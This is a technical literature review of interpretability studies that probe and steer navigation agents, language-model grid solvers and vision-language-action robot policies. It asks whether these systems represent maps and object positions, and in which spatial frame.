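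Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed agents that navigated by sight to a point or an object. From the agents' internal activity, the researchers could decode which nearby locations the agent could reach, whether the target was visible and how far the agent had come from its start. Masking individual important neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour. This is evidence that the agents use the spatial information that can be decoded from them, but knowing which nearby locations are reachable is different from knowing the layout of the building.

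Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied a recurrent agent that learned to solve flat mazes from occasional rewards. They compared its activations with its paths using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of two sets of measurements that rise and fall together. The two were closely related, and disturbing the most informative dimensions of the activations sharply reduced performance, so the agent used something that the analysis had decoded. But the activations could match the paths because they encode the agent's next movements, even if the agent has no map of the maze. An edit to the activations that sent the agent to a different, predictable place would be stronger evidence of a map than one that only made it fail.

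*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant work on a real robot. The robot received its goal and its estimated position relative to the start, and during training its network also had to predict where the goal was relative to the robot's body. This directly trained the network to convert the goal's position from the start's frame to the body's frame. According to *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, a summary from NAVER LABS Europe, the laboratory behind the study, 262 real episodes showed that the agent uses its memory, which holds "elements of emerging maps". The map was therefore partly decoded from a memory that the robot uses, but this does not show that the robot's route depends on those map elements.

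### Maps of text grids

Language models can also act as navigating agents, moving through a written grid instead of a building. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

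The researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, added the coordinates of one cell, and trained probes to predict what was in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. A nonlinear probe labelled up to 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but was less reliable about walls.

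Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. However, the linear probe could not have succeeded. For each kind of cell c, it calculates

score_c(x, y) = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

and chooses the kind with the highest score. The activation h is the same for every cell in a grid, so it raises or lowers the score for "wall" equally everywhere. The coordinates affect the scores in the same way in every grid. Such a probe can only divide a grid into a few patches with straight edges, one for each kind of cell. It could not draw a maze even if the activations contained a perfect one.

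A linear probe with separate weights for each cell does not have this limitation. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained such probes on GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models. The probes labelled about 96–98% of cells correctly, compared with about 61% for always choosing a cell's most common label, and got every cell right in 72–80% of maps. The maps had only 5 × 5 cells and used a different text format, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But the result suggests that the earlier linear probe scored low because of its design, not because of how the model represents the map.

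In both studies, the prompt already contained the map, along with its rows, columns or coordinates. The probes therefore show that the activations retain that map in the frame the prompt used, but not that the model can assemble a map from separate observations.

The map also became harder to decode as the model worked towards a move. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned in writing to 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of a decoder for the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may have used the map and then no longer needed it, or it may have gone back to the grid in the prompt.

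### Does the agent follow the decoded map?

If the model relies on the decoded map, errors in the map should explain the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% were optimal in the true grid, so the decoded map predicted the moves less well than the true grid did. Of the moves that were not optimal in the true grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. Because several moves can be optimal at once, some of these mistakes would be optimal on almost any slightly inaccurate map. A comparison with randomly altered maps would show how many.

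They also tried activation patching, using pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and the best moves differed. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or just before the model named its move. Replacing the grid tokens in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. So a probe can decode the map, but these experiments do not show that the model uses the activations in which the probe found it.

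Arghal and colleagues left out grids that the agent has to explore, because GPT-OSS-20B often retraced its steps and entered known dead ends. Even GPT-5.1, a leading model at the time, made these mistakes. Luo and colleagues studied this kind of exploration. Their agents saw only the four neighbouring cells, and the prompt listed everything they had seen so far. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal in 13% of episodes, and in 81% it moved back and forth between the same cells at least once.

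The models apparently had the information they needed to choose better moves. A second set of linear probes recovered the number of steps from each cell to the goal, including where a known obstacle forced a detour. These distances were not in the prompt. A third probe estimated how good each of the four possible moves was. In 34–58% of situations, depending on the model, this probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2% of situations, the model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first.

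The probes may have partly learned to compute distances themselves, since they were trained on the correct distances in 1,200 maps. Luo and colleagues compared them with a rule that ignores obstacles. A stricter baseline would fit the same linear probe to the inputs alone, meaning the cell labels and the agent's position.

Steering along the probe's own directions had little effect on the model's choices. Luo and colleagues got a more consistent effect using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. From these pairs, they learned how activations change when the decoded distances for the four moves change, then added the corresponding change to the model's activations. In later layers, this made the model favour the better move, whereas random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. Over whole episodes on 100 test maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for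 the smaller Qwen model, from 59% to 68% for the larger one and from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the gain may have come from another step, in which they replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the best valid move according to the probe.

The study decodes a map and shows that editing activations linked to the value of each move changes the models' choices. But the edit specifies only how good the four moves are, not where the obstacles are, so it does not show that the models use the map to choose.

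### Writing a map from a video

*Mind over Space* (Zhu, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents *Video2Mental*, a benchmark in which VLMs have to build the map themselves. They watch a video of several minutes, filmed by a camera moving through a simulated building, then write down a map and use it to plan a route between two places. The map gives large landmarks, such as beds and sofas, as boxes in world coordinates, and smaller objects by their direction and distance from a landmark. A simulator follows the route, which counts as a success if it ends within 1 m of the target.

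Nine models without special training gave the target's position to within 1 m in 5.5% of cases on average, and their routes succeeded in 3.8%. The 3.8% is probably slightly too low, because one model's overall score is lower than its score on each of the three route lengths. The landmark boxes had an intersection over union with the true boxes of less than 5%. This measure is strict, since a 2 m × 1 m sofa drawn half a metre off in both directions scores 23%. But a score below 5% means that most landmarks were missing or far from their true places.

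Some of this failure may come from not knowing the coordinate frame rather than from misjudging the layout. The task's definition pairs each video image with the camera's position and heading in the building. A model that receives these numbers is given the coordinate frame, as the blind agents were. A model that receives only the images cannot know where the origin is, so it would score badly even if it knew exactly how the rooms were arranged.

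With the true map in the prompt, average success rose to about 18% for the target and 12% for the route. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a bigger obstacle than perception. But finding the target's position on a true map mostly requires looking it up, so the models may also have had trouble reading a long list of coordinates.

Training on the benchmark's own examples helped much more. NavMind, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained this way, scored 48.8% for the target and 38.0% for the route. Giving it the true map raised each score by less than one percentage point. Either its own maps were already good enough for planning, or its routes hardly depended on the written map. Giving the model a deliberately wrong map would distinguish between these explanations.

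*Video2Mental* tests maps that models write, not maps decoded from their activations. Untrained models do better when given the true map, so they make some use of it. The low scores do not rule out an internal layout that the models cannot express as coordinates.

### Navigation models built on VLMs

Some robots now navigate with VLMs trained to follow instructions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four of these models by changing their inputs and activations. They blurred parts of the current image, blurred stored images from earlier in the route, and deleted words from the instruction or replaced them with antonyms. They then measured how far the planned path shifted.

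All four models responded to changes in both images and text. The researchers marked the regions that a person would consider important for the next move, and 48–66% of the most influential 1% of pixels fell inside them. Relevant doors and stairs thus influenced the models, but so did much that seemed irrelevant.

The table gives success rates in percent after the researchers blurred a share of the stored images, beginning with the oldest.

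| Model | None blurred | 50% blurred | 70% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 30.6 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 32.8 | 14.2 |

The models clearly use their stored images, but they may not use them to build a map. The images also show which parts of the instruction the robot has completed, and a model can track that progress without representing where anything is.

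The steering experiments do not involve positions in the building either, only directions relative to the robot's body. In DualVLN, Makowski and colleagues held the activity of neurons associated with words such as "forward", "left" and "right" at fixed levels. Strengthening "left" and weakening "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. The test covered only five episodes, and the researchers report no comparison with random neurons.

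Another intervention steered AwareVLN to reason in writing before it moved, which it rarely did with an unfamiliar camera. On a real robot, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4% in just over 40 trials. But the researchers applied the steering only after the robot had failed, so the 74.4% includes successes after a second chance. They did not test how often the robot would have recovered without steering.

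The study shows that these models use semantic cues, stored images and concepts for movement, but it neither decodes a map nor tests whether the models use one. Testing for a map would require changing only the positions of things. For example, the stored images could show the same landmarks rearranged so that an out-of-sight target is to the left instead of the right. A model that remembers the layout should turn the other way, while one that only checks which landmarks it has passed should not.

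## What robot policies represent about positions

To pick up a cup, a robot arm needs the cup's position relative to its gripper. Researchers have therefore probed vision-language-action models for the positions of grippers and objects, and edited the models' activations to see how the arm's movement changes. Most of this work uses OpenVLA, which outputs movements as tokens, or the π family of policies. In the π family, π0-FAST also outputs tokens, while π0 and π0.5 have a separate action expert that generates movements.

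### Where the gripper is

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026) trained linear probes to read the gripper's position, orientation and opening from all four policies. They tested the π policies on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2. DROID and BridgeData V2 are collections of recordings of real robots. They averaged the activations of all the VLM's tokens at each layer and reported the best layer for each quantity.

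In every combination of policy and dataset, the probes recovered the gripper's coordinates with an R² of at least 0.81. For orientation, R² ranged from 0.53 to 0.99. The probes were less accurate at predicting the robot's next movement. Scores for movement fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while scores for position barely changed.

High scores for position are less impressive in the π policies because these also receive measurements of the robot's own state. If the prompt contains the gripper's coordinates, a probe can read them back. OpenVLA received only one image and the instruction, so the information about the gripper's position in its activations must have come from the image. But Buurmeijer and colleagues report no input-only baseline, so it is unclear how much the language model adds to what the image encoder supplies. They also don't specify whether they held out whole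 episodes from the probes' training data. If they held out only single frames, almost identical neighbouring frames in the training data could have raised the scores.

### Where the objects are

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear probes could read spatial relations from OpenVLA, such as "the bowl is to the left of the plate", and the stage of the task, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl. They recorded 50 successful rollouts, five for each of ten LIBERO tasks, and trained probes on the input embeddings and on all 32 layers. Probes on most layers were more than 90% accurate, while those on the input embeddings were clearly less accurate.

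The 90% figure means little without a baseline. Lu and colleagues dropped relations that were true in under 1% or over 99% of frames, but for a relation that is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is still right 95% of the time. The tasks also used the same objects in the same places, except for two black bowls, so a probe could infer nearly every relation from the task and the robot's progress through it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made probing easier. They don't define whose left "left of" refers to.

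In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with objects in unfamiliar places. They compared four versions of π0.5. The first learned only to act. The second and third also learned to predict how the encoder's image features would change over the next 16 steps, the second from the image tokens and the third from extra tokens. The fourth was a control whose image tokens had to predict feature changes taken from unrelated scenes.

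The table gives the R² of linear probes on image tokens in the final layer, for tasks that were not in the probes' training data. The last column gives the policies' success rate when objects are moved.

| Version of π0.5 | Object's position | Object relative to gripper | Object's movement over next 16 steps | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| Predicts from extra tokens | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 45.9 |
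| Predicts from image tokens | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 60.9 |
| Predicts unrelated scenes | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 42.8 |

The control encoded the objects' current positions in a form almost as easy to decode as the best version's, but it had the lowest success rate. Making positions easier to decode is therefore not enough to make a policy work when objects are moved.

Success was more closely related to how well a probe could predict the objects' movement, with a correlation of 0.82 at layer 12 across 12 trained policies. These policies came from only four training methods, with three runs each, so the correlation rests on few independent comparisons.

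Results from a real arm were similar. In three versions of the policy, probes had an error of about 49 mm when locating the container where the robot had to place an object, but these versions succeeded in 30%, 42% and 64% of attempts when a pot stood in an unfamiliar place. Each version had only 33 attempts, and the task also required grasping a small knob on the lid.

Kim and colleagues also measured how well a probe extrapolates. They trained a small vision encoder on simulated scenes, then fitted probes only to scenes in which the target object was near its usual place. R² for object positions was 0.94 in new scenes of this kind, but 0.57 when the target was farther out. The encoder was trained on both kinds of scene, so it may still represent the outlying positions, but in a form that does not extend linearly from the familiar ones.

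### How the scene will change

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether OpenVLA represents the effects of its actions. They averaged the embeddings of a scene's image patches into one vector e, and used the change in this vector over K steps as the target:

Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t

Molinari and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA's activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 to predict how the current embedding would change over a given number of steps. In 400 LIBERO episodes, the best R² was 0.09–0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52–0.67 for 30 steps, depending on the set of tasks. Probes given only the current embedding always did worse. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

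The baseline is weak, however. Averaging the patch embeddings discards much of the information about what is where. The language model can combine patches before the averaging, so its averaged activations may retain more information about the current scene. That would help a probe predict what comes next even if OpenVLA does not. A fairer baseline would give the probe the separate patch embeddings.

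The experiment also provides little evidence about spatial frames, because Δe is a change in the encoder's representation of an image and is not defined relative to any origin or axes in the room.

### Steering speed, height and direction

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons that link words to movement. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which adds up fixed vectors w_i, weighted by the activations f_i of its neurons:

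FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

Häon and colleagues compared each w_i with the model's output vocabulary to find the words it matched most closely. They then selected groups of neurons by theme, such as "slow" or "up", and held their activations at a fixed value while the policy ran.

In OpenVLA, the gripper moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. For "up", Häon and colleagues measured movement along a Y axis without stating its frame. The average movement was 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with those from the later half and 0.007 with those from the earlier half. Buurmeijer and colleagues treat z as the vertical axis in LIBERO. If Häon and colleagues used the same axes, Y is horizontal, and these results do not show that "up" raised the gripper.

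They also trained π0-FAST on a real arm, using demonstrations in which people carried a toy at low, medium and high heights. The instructions never mentioned height. Steering six "low" neurons gave the lowest paths over ten rollouts, while steering "high" or random neurons had little effect. In a similar test of speed, steering "slow" neurons shortened the planned steps, but steering "fast" neurons did not lengthen them. The robot executed only the unsteered plans in that test, so the results don't show how steering "slow" neurons affects a full rollout.

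Speed is a manner of moving, with no origin or axes. "Up" is a direction, which needs an axis but no origin. Height could be a coordinate or a manner of moving. The "low" neurons might reduce the height above the robot's base that the policy aims for, or they might make the robot carry things close to whatever is underneath. Raising the table by 10 cm would help distinguish these explanations. If the neurons set a height above the base, the steered path should stay at that height as far as the table allows. If they set a clearance, the path should rise with the table.

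These experiments connect words with movement, as a shared frame would have to. But a word like "low" describes how to carry the toy, not where anything is.

Buurmeijer and colleagues derived their steering directions from measurements instead of words. In one experiment, a probe with weights w estimated how high π0.5 would lift an object in LIBERO. When the estimate ξ̂ exceeded a maximum ξ_max, they added the smallest vector that brought it back to the limit:

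u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) w / ‖w‖²

If the probe's estimate is 14 cm and the limit is 10 cm, adding u lowers the estimate by exactly 4 cm. Changing the estimate may not change how the arm moves, so Buurmeijer and colleagues ran 100 rollouts per method. The edit made the robot much more likely to keep the lift below 10 cm or, in a separate test, above 20 cm, and the robot still usually completed the task. Häon and colleagues' method kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never kept it above 20 cm. Their real arm showed a similar difference between "low" and "high".

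The probe-based edits also influenced choices other than coordinates. On a real robot, they increased the rate of grasping a mug by the handle from 14% to 74%, and the rate of choosing a banana over a metal fork to put in a blender from 52% to 100%. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not compare these edits with edits of equal size in random directions. The lift result shows that editing activations associated with lift height can change the movement, but the policy need not store the object's height as a coordinate.

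### Features that nobody labelled in advance

Before looking for position codes among an SAE's features, researchers can test whether the SAE has kept what the policy needs by replacing the policy's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that averaging over action tokens cut π0.5's success from 81% to 3%, despite good reconstruction. A likely reason is that these tokens represent successive steps of a movement. For example, moving the gripper 2 cm left and then 2 cm right averages to no movement.

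Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained SAEs on individual tokens. When the SAE reconstructions replaced the original activations, π0.5 still succeeded in over 95% of rollouts at every layer tested. OpenVLA was much more fragile. At layer 16, its success rate fell from 68% to zero, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's movements into the wrong bins, and that these errors build up over a rollout.

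Their method looks for features tied to events. It first approximates the gripper's path with as few straight lines as possible while staying close to the original. The ends of these lines often mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The method groups similar moments using images, the robot's state and the time elapsed, then ranks features by how clearly their activation spikes, rises or falls at those moments.

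To test a feature, Jin and colleagues multiplied its strength z_i by α and added only the resulting change to the activation h:

h' = h + (α − 1) z_i d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature. The table gives success rates in percent after they removed one feature at a time, averaged over the top few features of each kind. Ranges cover the different layers.

| Where they removed the feature | No removal | Tied to events | Most active over the task | Random |
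|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, VLM, four layers | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5, action expert, four layers | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

Removing a single feature from the VLM of π0.5 changed little. Grant, Zhao and Wang likewise found that removing one feature often changed nothing, perhaps because other features carry the same information. In the action expert, removing a highly ranked feature usually stopped the policy from working, whether or not the feature was tied to events. This suggests that the expert depends on these features for movement in general. OpenVLA was the only model in which features tied to events mattered more than features that were merely active.

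Gentler edits changed how high the robot lifted a bowl. At layer 5 of the action expert, making one feature 1.5 times as strong raised the maximum lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and doing the same to another feature raised it by 7.2 cm in a second task. All 50 attempts succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample, so its effect on lift was unrelated to its ranking. These results don't show that either feature encodes the bowl's height, because larger upward steps would also lift the bowl higher.

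Other SAE studies start from failures. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied rollouts in which a robot acts as though it had achieved something it hasn't. For example, it closes its gripper on empty air and then moves to the destination as if carrying the object. They trained SAEs on the image tokens of OpenVLA and π0.5, and measured each feature separately in regions such as the gripper and the target object. For each feature and region, they averaged the highest activation per rollout over all rollouts with the same outcome, and calculated

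score = m_hallucination − ½(m_success + m_other failure)

Features with high scores tended to activate around when the robot acted on the false state. Lee and colleagues retrained the policies to suppress these features and strengthen those typical of success. On average, hallucinations fell by 21.7 percentage points and success rose by 22.1.

The features might represent the false belief that the gripper is holding the object, or they might correctly detect that the gripper is closed and empty. Either kind of feature would be active at those moments. The improvement after retraining doesn't show which kind these are, because retraining changed the policies' weights and strengthened other features at the same time. In both cases, the features concern whether the gripper is holding the object, which a policy can represent without coordinates.

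Ahmed and colleagues also use SAE features to detect and explain failures, but their naming rule leaves the frame of a spatial feature ambiguous.

### Whether the camera, robot and objects moved independently

A probe can identify which frame a policy uses to represent positions only if the camera, the robot's base and the objects move independently. The table lists what moved in the experiments that come closest to measuring or changing a represented position, including *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which used simulated houses.

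| Study | Policy and layers | Quantity and its frame | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA, all layers | Relations between objects, frame not stated | Two bowls and the arm |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Four policies, best layer of the VLM | Gripper pose, in each dataset's coordinates | The arm and objects; also the camera between DROID scenes |
| Kim and colleagues | π0.5, final layer | Object positions, and positions relative to the gripper | Objects and the arm |
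| Häon and colleagues | π0-FAST, neurons from several layers | Gripper height above the base | The arm, and objects slightly |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, action expert, layer 5 | Height of a lifted bowl | The arm and objects |
| Study in simulated houses | A policy with a VLM and an external camera | Gripper and object positions, in the base frame | The arm and objects, independently |

None of these studies can identify which spatial frame the policies use to represent positions. Most moved only the arm and the objects. A wrist camera does not help identify the frame, because it moves with the gripper.

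The experiments on height also cannot distinguish the robot's base frame from the room's frame, because the vertical direction is the same in both when the robot is on a level table. Turning the camera would not resolve this, even if it showed that a "lift" direction did not depend on the picture.

DROID comes closest to testing whether policies account for the camera's position, because it was recorded in many places with cameras in different positions relative to the robot. A probe that relied on one fixed conversion from the picture to the robot's coordinates should do badly there, yet the scores for gripper position were about as high as in LIBERO. But the π policies tested on DROID receive measurements of the robot's state, which could explain the scores. A more informative test would use a policy without these measurements, such as OpenVLA, and score the probes only on camera positions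 absent from their training data.

Steering the gripper sideways would reveal more about a policy's spatial frame than steering it up or down, because viewing the table from the opposite side reverses left and right but not up and down. In π0 and π0-FAST, Buurmeijer and colleagues found activation directions for all six components of the gripper's movement and rotation, and stronger pushes along them generally produced larger changes in the planned movement. Researchers could move the camera to the opposite side of the table and reuse the direction that had moved the gripper to the robot's left. The gripper would still move to the robot's left if that direction were defined relative to the robot's base, but to the robot's right if it were defined relative to the camera image. The edit would have to be made in an early layer, because activations close to the output have to specify movement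 in the frame of the robot's commands, whatever frame the policy used to locate objects.

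## Which coordinates a robot arm follows when it reaches

When someone moves a cup before a robot reaches for it, the arm's path shows which position the policy used. The arm may go to the cup's current position or to where cups stood during training. Researchers have run this test on several VLAs, and one group has also copied activations from one task into another to find out what the action expert stores.

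### Reaching for where an object used to be

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested π0 and three other VLAs that had learned LIBERO's standard tasks. In the LIBERO-Object set, the robot must put a named item, such as alphabet soup, in a basket. The item is in the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top right corner in the other five. When Li moved the item anywhere else, all four VLAs failed every time. The gripper still went to the old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

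In a second test, Li left the items in place but changed the instruction to ask for the cream cheese whenever the original target was in the centre and for the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner. The policies still picked up the original target in 86–99% of attempts, although the cream cheese and the soup were elsewhere in the scene. Li calls this spatial overfitting, meaning that the policy has linked an object's name to the place where the object stood in training.

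A policy could also pass the second test by recognising the layout and ignoring the words. This explanation is at least as good for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that the model succeeded in 96% of attempts at LIBERO-Object with an empty instruction. π0 did need an instruction, since it succeeded in only 28% of attempts with a blank one, but naming the wrong object worked almost as well (94%) as naming the right one (98%). Li doesn't report asking for the cream cheese when the target was in the corner, which would have shown whether the name selects a place or whether any familiar sentence is enough.

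Li also steered π0 with recorded activations. For each training task, Li averaged the activations of the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations, separately for each token and layer. When the instruction was blank, adding these averages restored success to 81–94%. Shifting gradually from one task's averages to another's made π0 pick up an object as in the first task and put it down as in the second. On 20 such new combinations, this raised success from 9% to 83%.

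Four of the combinations involved swapped objects. In one, a carton of orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle stood within reach where the cream cheese had been. When steered with the activations and word vectors from a wine-bottle task, π0 moved to the bottle's old position and took the juice. It succeeded in 85% of attempts at these four tasks.

### Policies trained on varied layouts

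LIBERO-Object gives a policy little reason to track objects, because its targets appear in only two places. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) trained nine policies on 3,629 simulated demonstrations with a low-cost arm and tested them on many layouts. When the task was to put a single object in a bin, and both moved between episodes, the strongest policies succeeded in 90–93% of episodes. An arm that went to a remembered place could not do this. Spatial overfitting therefore seems to come from the training data and not to be inevitable in learned policies, although Hickok did not test objects in places that the demonstrations never covered.

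The same policies succeeded in only 34–44% of episodes when they had to put an object next to another or between two others. π0.5 averaged 41.0% across all tasks and kinds of object. Placing a toy between two others is harder because nothing marks the destination, so the policy has to work it out from the positions of both. Hickok hand-labelled the failures of another policy, GR00T N1.6. With familiar objects, 62% of its failures on the spatial tasks in simulation and 69% on a real arm were placement errors, in which the robot handled the right object but put it in the wrong place.

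A policy can succeed on new layouts without following the instruction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, tested the two abilities separately with a policy built like π0.5, using a frozen VLM and a newly trained action expert. In 469 attempts, the layout was new and the instruction reversed the spatial relation from training. In another 700, the layout was from training, but the instruction specified a different object or place from the one in the demonstration. The table gives the results in percent, and "Towards target" includes attempts in which the robot headed for the right target without finishing.

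| Policy | New layout: towards target | New layout: completed | Familiar layout, new target: towards target | Familiar layout, new target: completed | Familiar layout, new target: wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy | 41.6 | 27.9 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| VLM also fine-tuned | 43.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 | 9.6 | 68.1 |
| Started from training on DROID | 40.1 | 24.7 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 66.0 |
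| Correct target marked with a dot | 60.3 | 44.8 | 38.0 | 24.9 | 43.9 |

The basic policy did worse in layouts from its training than in new ones. Each training layout had been paired with a particular target, and in 70% of attempts the robot committed to something other than the target now requested. In one failure, the robot was asked for the largest food item, a box of oatmeal, but reached for the bag of chips from the original demonstration. In new layouts, the policy still chose a wrong target in 38.2% of attempts, nearly as often as it headed for the right one.

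Marking the target with a dot in the camera image helped much more than additional training, so part of the problem is working out which object the words refer to. But even with the dot, the robot committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of attempts, because something in the familiar scene influenced it more than the dot did.

A robot may use its starting position as a cue for which object to reach for. In the demonstrations for one task, the requested book was always on the same side. Chen and colleagues added a movement to the beginning of each demonstration so that the robot started equally far from both books. Wrong choices fell from 79.7% to 43.5%, and the share of attempts that headed for the right book or reached it rose from 11.6% to 36.2%. The share of attempts that completed the task stayed at 10.1%.

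These failures do not show whether the policy is reaching for the old object or for its old coordinates, because the layout is the same as in training and the bag of chips has not moved. Distinguishing the two requires moving the object, as Li did.

Policies can also fail when the target stays where it was. An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added one irrelevant object to the scene and changed only its position. They tested five policies, including π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. If p(z) is the probability of failure with the extra object at position z, and p̄ is the average over all positions, a blind spot is a connected region in which

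p(z) ≥ p̄ + δ

for a chosen margin δ. To find such regions, An and colleagues divided the table into a grid and looked for cells where the policy failed more often than elsewhere. Overall failure rates ranged from 15% to 58%, and the failures clustered in particular regions. Additional demonstrations with the object in those regions reduced the failure rate by 40–85%.

A policy that only replayed a stored path would move the same way with an extra object present, unless the arm hit it. Some of these failures may be collisions. The others would mean that the position of an irrelevant object affects the movement, which fits neither pure replay nor reliable tracking of the target.

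### Writing one task's activations into another

In training, each object tends to appear in its usual place, so a feature that responds to the wine bottle may encode either the bottle or its location. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature at a time cannot separate the two, so they replaced a whole stage of the computation instead.

The researchers first recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A. For π0.5, they recorded layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action tokens. They then started task B, which had its own scene and instruction. Each time the policy planned a movement, they replaced the activations in those two layers with the ones from the same point in task A and let the network finish its computation. The robot carried out the resulting movement, the cameras captured the new scene, and the researchers repeated the edit until the recorded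 activations ran out.

Grant and colleagues reasoned that if the copied activations represented an idea such as "pick up the cup", the policy would move the arm to the cup in the new scene. If they represented coordinates, the arm would go to where the cup had been in task A. Success at task B fell to 2.6%, and in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes the movements resembled task A's more than task B's. They conclude that the expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a stored movement tied to fixed places in the workspace.

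As a control, they injected random vectors of the same length. The movements were closer to task A's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. The effect therefore depends on what the recorded activations contain, not just on disturbing the network.

### How ties and metrics change the rates

The main measure compares the direction of each movement a_t with the movements of uninjected runs of both tasks:

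Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t^A) − cos(a_t, a_t^B)

A positive value means the movement is closer to task A's. The two tasks often require similar movements, for example when both begin by lowering the gripper. If task A's movement is (1, 0) and task B's is (0.98, 0.20), a perfect copy of task A's movement has a Δ_t of only 0.02. Grant and colleagues treat values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and leave them out of their headline rates. They also report rates over all steps, counting a step as following task A only if its value is above zero.

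| Policy | Follows task A, ties left out, % | Follows task A, ties included, % | Measure for the rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | Action |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | Action |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | Action |
| X-VLA | – | 52.8 | Gripper velocity |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | Gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | Classified by episode, no ties |

π0.5 had almost no ties, so its rate doesn't change. In X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties. The remaining 40% nearly all favoured task A, which by itself accounts for the 39.5% in the table. Almost none of the ties therefore counted towards task A. Small random differences would fall on both sides of zero, so many of these ties may be exactly zero, which the second rule counts against task A. Leaving ties out makes the injection look more powerful than it was over the whole movement, and including them this way makes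 it look weaker.

For GR00T N1.5, the choice of measure matters more than the ties. The velocity measure covers only where the gripper moves, while an action also includes the gripper's rotation and opening. The injection stopped GR00T from ever completing task B in the main test, but by the velocity measure the arm followed task A's path in only 6.7% of 180 episodes.

The 52.1% for SmolVLA is an average of two experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, which is the figure to compare with π0.5, and injecting into its VLM gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its VLM and expert layers alternate, but their edit was also weaker in this model. SmolVLA's code made it impractical to overwrite a layer's whole output, so they replaced only what the layer's feed-forward block adds.

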